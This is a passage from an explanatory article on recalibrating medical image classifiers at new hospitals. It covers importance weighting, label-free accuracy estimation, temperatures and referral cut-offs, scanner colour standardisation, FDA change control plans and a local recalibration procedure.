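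2. For each source calibration image, take the discriminator's probability d that it came from the target and calculate the weight w = (n_s/n_t) × d/(1 − d), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target images in the mix. The weight estimates how many times more common such an image is at the target.
3. Multiply each calibration image's loss by its weight, and choose the T that minimises the weighted average.

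Pampari and Ermon weight the NLL in this way. Park and colleagues weight the Brier score instead. They first apply temperature scaling to the discriminator, because errors in d become errors in the weights. TransCal, the method in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020), weights the ECE.

The method works in the earlier example of scarred lungs. Suppose 100 of 600 source images and all 600 target images show scarring. Then 600 of the 700 scarred images in the mix come from the target, so d = 6/7 and w = 6. The other source images get a weight of zero. The weighted accuracy is therefore the classifier's 80% accuracy on scarred lungs, and the fitted temperature is 2.89, which is the correct temperature for the specialist hospital.

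The example also shows a drawback, which is that only 100 of the 600 labels affect the result. A calibration split of 202 images, the size used in the earlier chest radiograph study, would contain about 34 scarred patients. By the earlier formula, the fitted confidence would then be off by about 5.5 points on average.

### When importance weighting fails

The method assumes that images like those from the target hospital also occur at the source hospital, and that a given image has the same probability of disease at both. A change of scanner can violate both assumptions.

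If the scanners leave visibly different noise or borders, the discriminator can identify the hospital from these alone. Nearly all source images then get weights close to zero. Suppose 200 source images have a weight of 0.001 and one unusual image has a weight of 1. That single image accounts for 1/1.2, or 83%, of the total weight, so the temperature depends mostly on whether the classifier classified it correctly. Gong and colleagues show that the possible gap between source and target loss grows with the variance of the weights. They also use this result to argue for calibrating on several hospitals, which makes it more likely that some images resemble the target's.

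One remedy is to even out the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that a lower power makes the estimate more stable but corrects less of the shift. With a power of 0.5, the unusual image's share of the total weight falls from 83% to about 14%. The temperature also moves back towards the one fitted without weights.

Another way to reduce the variance is to train the discriminator, as Pampari and Ermon do, on the network's features, which vary less between hospitals than raw pixels do. But the second assumption then has to hold for features, so images with the same features must have the same probability of disease at both hospitals, even if the images themselves differ.

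The second assumption can fail even when the images overlap well. In the earlier example, a sharper mammography scanner makes normal tissue look speckled. On the old scanner, most images with many specks show cancer, and the classifier is usually right about them. The new scanner produces many speckled images of healthy breasts. Importance weighting gives the old speckled images more weight because they resemble the new ones, so it overestimates the classifier's accuracy on the new speckled images. It could lower the temperature when the new hospital needs a higher one.

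A change in prevalence violates the same assumption, because an ambiguous image is less likely to show disease where the disease is rare. A change in diagnostic standards also violates it.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, avoid importance weights because the weights become unstable when some images are much more common at the target. They derive a weaker condition under which a classifier stays calibrated when the mix of images changes, and build it into a loss for adapting the network to unlabelled target images. A hospital that can't retrain a vendor's network couldn't use this method.

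### Choosing a temperature from an estimated accuracy

As the earlier derivation showed, fitting a temperature roughly amounts to making the model's average confidence equal to its accuracy. The new hospital can calculate average confidence at any temperature without labels, so if it can also estimate accuracy, it can choose the T that makes the two equal.

There are several ways to estimate accuracy without labels:

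- **Difference of confidences** assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence. If confidence drops from 92% to 84% and the source accuracy was 90%, the estimate is 82%.
- **Average thresholded confidence** finds the threshold that a share of source images equal to the source accuracy exceeds. If the source accuracy is 90% and 90% of source images have a confidence above 70%, the threshold is 70%. If only 75% of target images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.
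- **Regression on altered images** measures the accuracy on many altered copies of the source data, and how far the features of each copy lie from the originals. A line through these points then predicts the accuracy from the distance between source and target features.

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, turned such estimates into a calibration method, Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration:

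1. Measure the accuracy at the source and estimate it at the target.
2. Sort the source images by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and measure the accuracy in each group.
3. Multiply each group's accuracy by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy.
4. Sort the target images by confidence and divide them into the same number of groups.
5. Choose the T that brings the average confidence in each target group closest to the accuracy from step 3.

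If two groups have source accuracies of 80% and 100%, the overall source accuracy is 90%, and the estimated target accuracy is 72%, then the ratio of target to source accuracy is 0.8. The method therefore looks for a temperature that gives the target groups confidences near 64% and 80%.

Step 3 assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every group. This can be a problem for two-class medical tasks, where confidence is never below 50%. A group with 60% source accuracy would get a target value of 48%, which no temperature can match.

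### How these methods compared on everyday images

Penso and Goldberger tested their method on four collections of everyday images. The table shows averages over nine transfers between photographs, drawings and product images. An adaptation method had already adjusted the networks to the unlabelled target. The ECE uses bins with equal numbers of images.

| Method | Average T | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
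| No scaling | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| Source-fitted temperature | 1.87 | 0.167 |
| Importance weighting, Park and colleagues | 1.46 | 0.244 |
| Importance weighting, TransCal | 1.57 | 0.221 |
| Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| Oracle temperature | 2.86 | 0.052 |

Both importance weighting methods, Park and colleagues' method and TransCal, did worse than the plain source-fitted temperature. In the transfer from product images to clip art, they gave temperatures of 0.50 and 0.96, while the oracle temperature was 3.49. Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration gave 2.93.

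To find out why, Penso and Goldberger sorted the source images in one transfer into five groups by how much they resembled the target images. The network was about equally accurate on all five groups, and more accurate on them than on the target images. Reweighting the groups therefore could not reveal the drop in accuracy. The adaptation method may have contributed to this, because such methods are designed to make source and target features similar, which makes them harder for the discriminator to tell apart. Importance weighting might work somewhat better with an unadapted network.

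None of these tests used medical images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration, tests the method only on the everyday collections, although it uses medical images to test calibration with unreliable labels.

### When the accuracy estimate is wrong

In the example with logits of size 4, an error in the estimated accuracy becomes an equal error in confidence. If the true accuracy at the target is 80% and the estimate is 85%, the hospital chooses T = 2.31 and the classifier is 5 points overconfident, compared with 15 points at the source-fitted temperature. But if the accuracy had stayed at 95% and the estimate were 90%, the hospital would replace a correct temperature with one that makes the classifier 5 points underconfident.

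In Penso and Goldberger's tests, the accuracy estimates were typically off by 3 to 6 points. On the images in the table above, averaged over three adaptation methods, regression on altered images was off by 3.3 points and gave an ECE of 0.087, while average thresholded confidence was off by 5.1 points and gave an ECE of 0.101. Using the true accuracy gave an ECE of 0.062. On another collection, average thresholded confidence gave the better estimate and the lower ECE, so no estimator was best everywhere.

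Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, provide evidence from medical images, though they estimated accuracy to monitor classifiers and not to choose temperatures. They trained a skin lesion classifier on HAM10000 and applied it to seven collections from other institutions. They also tested classifiers on two sets of small everyday photographs with artificial distortions. The table gives the average error over the three tasks, with one correction for all classes and with a separate one for each predicted class:

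| Method of estimating accuracy | One correction | Correction per predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with source-fitted T | 7.3 points | 7.1 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |

The first row also measures transfer directly. With a temperature chosen to match accuracy at the source, average confidence differed from target accuracy by a mean of 7.3 points, and the ECE can't be smaller than that gap. Choosing the temperature to match the accuracy estimate from average thresholded confidence would have reduced the gap to 4.4 points.

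Separate corrections help because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. These errors offset each other at the source, but not if the mix of classes changes, as it did between HAM10000 and Barcelona. In an extreme test on everyday photographs, Li and colleagues kept only the two rarest classes. Separate corrections reduced the average error from the 27.0 points seen with one correction to 21.7, which left most of it in place.

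### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

Methods that use only the scores cannot detect a drop in accuracy that leaves the scores unchanged. In the scarred lung example, every image has a logit of size 4 at both hospitals, so average confidence and the share of images above a threshold are the same at both. Methods based on either quantity, or on the difference in average confidence between sites, therefore estimate an accuracy of 95% when the true value is 80%. A method that uses the images or their features might detect the scarring.

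Using the images as well doesn't remove the problem entirely. If two hospitals had identical images but different labelling standards, no method could identify the right temperature from unlabelled data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) makes the general point for radar that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data and a detector's outputs usually don't determine its true performance.

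A second model can add information, but it also adds its own errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) compares a specialised classifier with a large general-purpose model. It sets the general model's temperature so that the two models' probabilities match as closely as possible on unlabelled test images. As the paper acknowledges, the specialised classifier is often overconfident on new data, so the general model's temperature inherits part of that error.

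Thresholded confidence had an average error of 4.4 points in Li and colleagues' tests. By the earlier formula, if the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from about 53 randomly chosen labelled images would have the same error. Labelling more images reduces the sampling error, but collecting more unlabelled images doesn't correct an estimator whose assumptions fail at the new hospital.

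## The case for and against recalibrating at every site

Even a few dozen local labels can be very useful for recalibration, but researchers disagree about whether every hospital should recalibrate every classifier it installs. Gabbualoy and colleagues conclude from their mammography results that local recalibration is necessary for safe deployment. Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, consider it infeasible to adjust and validate a model at each new site and propose standardising the scanners instead.

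### Why a hospital might recalibrate

A source-fitted temperature left a small error in Barcelona and a very large one in the blood-cell laboratories. The ECE at the source was low in both cases, so the developer could not have known which hospitals needed a correction.

Refitting takes only seconds once the labels exist, and a hospital needs many of those labels anyway to check whether the classifier still works there. In the mammography study, with specificity held at 95%, the networks detected 31% to 47% of cancers on the US images but only 11% to 22% at the three foreign sites.

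Hwang, Kim and colleagues made an early case for recalibration in *Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning* (2020). They ran a commercial classifier on the radiographs of 1,135 consecutive emergency patients. The classifier ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.949, but overestimated the probability of an abnormality, with an average calibration error of 0.069. They then tried eight corrections on 1,000 random splits of the data, each time fitting the corrections on 681 radiographs and testing them on the other 454.

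All eight corrections lowered the average error, to between 0.015 and 0.036, but at least one worsened calibration as measured by Spiegelhalter's Z. This statistic compares the Brier score with the score expected if the probabilities were correct, and values further from zero indicate worse calibration. It was 2.3 before correction and between 0.8 and 4.4 afterwards. Only the recalibration constant, which usually means a single number added to every patient's log-odds, improved it significantly. Temperature scaling can't add a constant, so it might have been the wrong correction for this hospital.

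### Temperature and decision threshold

Better probabilities matter most where staff act on them, for example by referring every patient above a cut-off c. The classifier refers a patient when σ(z/T) ≥ c, which is the same as

z ≥ T × ln[c/(1 − c)]

If the hospital changes T and moves c so that the right-hand side stays the same, it refers exactly the same patients as before. If it keeps the cut-off fixed, the effect depends on which side of 50% the cut-off lies. The table uses the two temperatures from the earlier example with logits of one size:

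| Cut-off | Logit needed at T = 1.36 | Logit needed at T = 2.89 | Effect of raising T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.99 | −6.35 | More referrals |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 90% | 2.99 | 6.35 | Fewer referrals |

To keep referring the same patients after this change, a hospital with a 90% cut-off would have to lower it to 74%.

Correcting the temperature can do harm if nobody reconsiders the referral cut-off. Suppose there are equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and their logits follow bell curves with means of 3 and −3. If the standard deviation of both curves is 3 at the source hospital and 4.5 at the target, the best temperature rises from 1.5 to about 3.4. Suppose also that the target hospital refers patients whose predicted probability of disease is at least 90%. With the old temperature, it refers 47% of its sick patients, and 85% of the patients it refers are sick. With the new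 temperature, the second figure rises to 94%, but the hospital refers only 16% of its sick patients.

Which result is better depends on why someone chose 90%. If an unnecessary referral is nine times as bad as a missed case, then 90% is the right cut-off for calibrated probabilities, and the hospital should refit the temperature and keep the cut-off. If the developer instead chose 90% because it gave good sensitivity at the source, the hospital should choose a new cut-off from its own data, and the temperature will not affect who gets referred.

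### Breast screening in Scotland

Breast screening in north-east Scotland shows how much a local cut-off can matter. Researchers there ran a commercial program, Mia, on 55,916 past screening examinations. Its developer had not evaluated it on the service's model of mammography machine. The AUC was 0.95, but at the developer's preset cut-off of 0.11 the program would have recalled nearly half of the women.

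The developer then set new cut-offs with local data. A first attempt, at 0.29, exposed another problem. Four of the five machines had received a software upgrade during the study period, and the program's monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% after it. The human readers' performance did not suffer. The developer therefore set one cut-off for each software version, 0.27 and 0.43. The results on the 45,444 examinations not used for setting them were:

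| Reader | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Program, preset cut-off | 48.3% | 298 |
| Program, local cut-offs | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The local cut-offs spared about 16,000 women a recall, but the program missed 21 cancers that it had previously flagged. The recall rate was still above the 9% that the UK accepts for its usual system of two readers.

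This is evidence for local cut-offs, but it is little evidence for or against local temperatures. With the cut-off fixed at 0.11, producing the same recalls would have required a temperature of 0.48 before the upgrade and 0.13 after it. The post-upgrade temperature would have turned a score of 60% into 96%. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds (1.1 before the upgrade and 1.8 after it) would have produced the same recalls without making the high scores more extreme. The researchers did not test whether the resulting probabilities would have been calibrated.

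### Why a hospital might leave the classifier alone

The Scottish work also shows how much data local adjustment can require. The developer used data from 200 confirmed cancers and from 4,000 women counted as healthy because they had a clear screening result three years later. A hospital that has just installed a classifier has neither group. The service found about eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, so collecting 200 takes roughly 25,000 examinations. After the upgrade, there were so few cancers that the developer needed 35 extra cases from one machine. The researchers doubted that many centres would have enough data or expertise to make these adjustments themselves, and suggested national datasets for setting cut-offs.

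A hospital that refits the temperature on 30 images because the procedure requires it may replace a small calibration error with a larger one, as the earlier model showed.

Recalibrating at every site also means maintaining many temperatures. A developer with 100 customers, each with four scanners, could have 400, and someone has to make sure that each scanner uses the right one. The same image can also get a probability of 95% at one hospital and 80% at another. Both can be correct for their own hospital's patients, but the difference may confuse a doctor who works at both.

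These drawbacks are good reasons not to refit routinely, but weaker reasons not to check calibration, since avoiding them leaves the underlying error in place. A hospital that can't collect enough labels to check a classifier doesn't know whether the displayed probabilities are right, whichever temperature it uses.

### Standardising the scanner instead

Ji and colleagues try to remove one cause of the error before the image reaches the classifier. They use a glass slide with patches of stained material whose colours the manufacturer has measured precisely. A laboratory scans this slide, compares the scanned colours with the measured ones, and derives a colour profile for its scanner. Software then uses the profile to convert every image to a standard colour space. This process requires no labelled patients.

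Researchers trained a prostate cancer classifier on 3,651 biopsy slides from a Stockholm trial and tested it on slides from three hospitals, each with a different scanner. They did this once with the original colours and once with corrected colours in both training and testing. Kappa measures how well the classifier's cancer grades agree with the pathologists', with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Pathologists typically reach a kappa of 0.5 to 0.8 with each other.

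| Hospital | Slides | Kappa, original | Kappa, corrected | AUC, original | AUC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska, Sweden | 229 | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| Aarhus, Denmark | 72 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Stavanger, Norway | 860 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.982 | 0.976 |

The AUC for detecting cancer barely changed, while the calibration curves improved markedly. In Stavanger, sensitivity at a fixed cut-off rose from 51.8% to 90.4% and specificity fell from 99.7% to 95.9%. The scanner had mainly shifted the scores relative to the cut-off, much as the software upgrade did in Scotland.

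Two purely computational ways of matching colours were less dependable. In Stavanger, a generative network with 368 local images to learn from did as well as the slide, but in Aarhus, where it had 30, it reached a kappa of only 0.368. The other method's kappa in Stavanger was 0.281, well below the result with no correction. A second classifier, built on a large pretrained pathology model, gained less from the slide, and only its improvement in Stavanger was statistically significant.

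These results are a good reason to standardise scanners, but they don't remove the need for local checks. Ji and colleagues used 100 labelled slides from Karolinska to choose their cut-offs there. The classifier also had to be trained on corrected images, so a hospital can't simply add the calibration slide to a product it already owns. The calibration slide doesn't correct for differences in staining, which happens before scanning, or in cancer prevalence. About 80% of the training slides showed cancer, compared with 29% in Stavanger, and by the earlier formula this difference alone would lower the correct log-odds by 2.3. One of the researchers works for the calibration slide's manufacturer.

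### What regulators allow

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. An exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. Once the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

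FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers changes that differ between devices because of "the unique characteristics of a specific clinical site". The plan has to state which local conditions justify a change. The current version, issued under the same title in August 2025, still allows local adaptations within the device's intended use, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

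A manufacturer may recalibrate a cleared classifier for one hospital if its authorised plan includes that change. Without such a plan, it has to judge whether the new temperature could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A significant effect is hard to rule out when staff use a fixed cut-off, because a new temperature changes who gets referred.

Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer must keep closely to its plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software to suit particular sites and installs the result only there, which needs no new submission. In a variant, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, which does need a new submission. By the same logic, a manufacturer whose plan specifies biopsy labels could not refit a temperature to radiology reports without a new submission.

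The guidance is non-binding and addresses manufacturers, who must make every change under their own quality system. It mentions hospital technicians only as people who might install an update, and it gives hospitals no way to change the temperature of a purchased classifier themselves. A hospital can still measure calibration without changing the device and take the results to the manufacturer.

Many hospitals will find that their manufacturer has no predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for them to use. Most makers of AI devices did not have one between 2023 and 2025, according to a research letter described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Classifiers that hospitals build themselves are a separate matter, and former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according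 to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

FDA guidance does not apply in the EU or the UK, where hospitals and manufacturers have to follow their own regulators. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, has issued guidance intended to harmonise the rules on change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

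### A procedure for one hospital

Suppose a hospital has bought a two-class classifier with a temperature of 1.36 fitted on source data and an AUC of 0.90 on that data. The hospital refers patients whose predicted probability is above 90%. The hospital and the manufacturer could proceed as follows.

1. **Set the rules before looking at results.** They decide which test or reading counts as the correct diagnosis, why the cut-off is 90%, and which AUC would be too low to be useful, here 0.80. The FDA expects manufacturers to fix their acceptance criteria in advance in the same way.

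2. **Collect a local sample.** The hospital labels one image from each of 900 consecutive patients, of whom 180 have the disease. It randomly assigns 600 patients to fitting and sets the other 300 aside, with the same share of disease in both groups.

3. **Check the AUC.** In the 600 patients it is 0.86, so they continue. Below 0.80 they would stop.

4. **Fit the calibration slope and intercept together.** The slope is 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.86, and the intercept is −0.05, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.25. The probabilities are too extreme, and there is no clear sign of a constant shift.

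5. **Choose a correction.** Here they choose a new temperature of 1.36/0.68 = 2.00, using this table:

| Result | Choice |
|---|---|
| Slope near 1 and intercept near 0, both with narrow intervals | No change |
| Slope clearly different from 1, intercept near 0 | New temperature: old T divided by the slope |
| Intercept clearly different from 0 | Platt scaling, or a prevalence correction if prevalence explains the shift |
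| AUC too low, or slope near or below zero | Reject the classifier or ask for retraining |
| Intervals too wide to decide | Keep the old temperature for now and collect more labels |

6. **Reconsider the cut-off.** A patient who scored 90% before now scores 82%. If 90% reflects the costs of the two kinds of error, the cut-off stays and the hospital refers fewer patients. If the hospital wants to refer the same patients as before, it lowers the cut-off to 82%.

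7. **Confirm on the 300 patients set aside.** They compare the NLL and Brier score at both temperatures on the same patients. With a slope of 0.68, the expected fall in NLL is only about 0.01, and on 300 patients the interval for the change will often include zero. This step can catch a serious mistake, such as a temperature applied twice, but the main evidence that a change was needed is the interval for the slope.

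8. **Repeat after a new scanner, a software upgrade or a change of protocol.** Between checks, the hospital tracks the share of patients above the cut-off, which takes no labels. After the Scottish upgrade, the program flagged 79 of 332 women in one month. Even the highest monthly rate before the upgrade would have meant about 44, and chance alone would rarely add more than 12. A hospital that sees such a jump should stop relying on the displayed probabilities until it has labelled enough new images to repeat the check.
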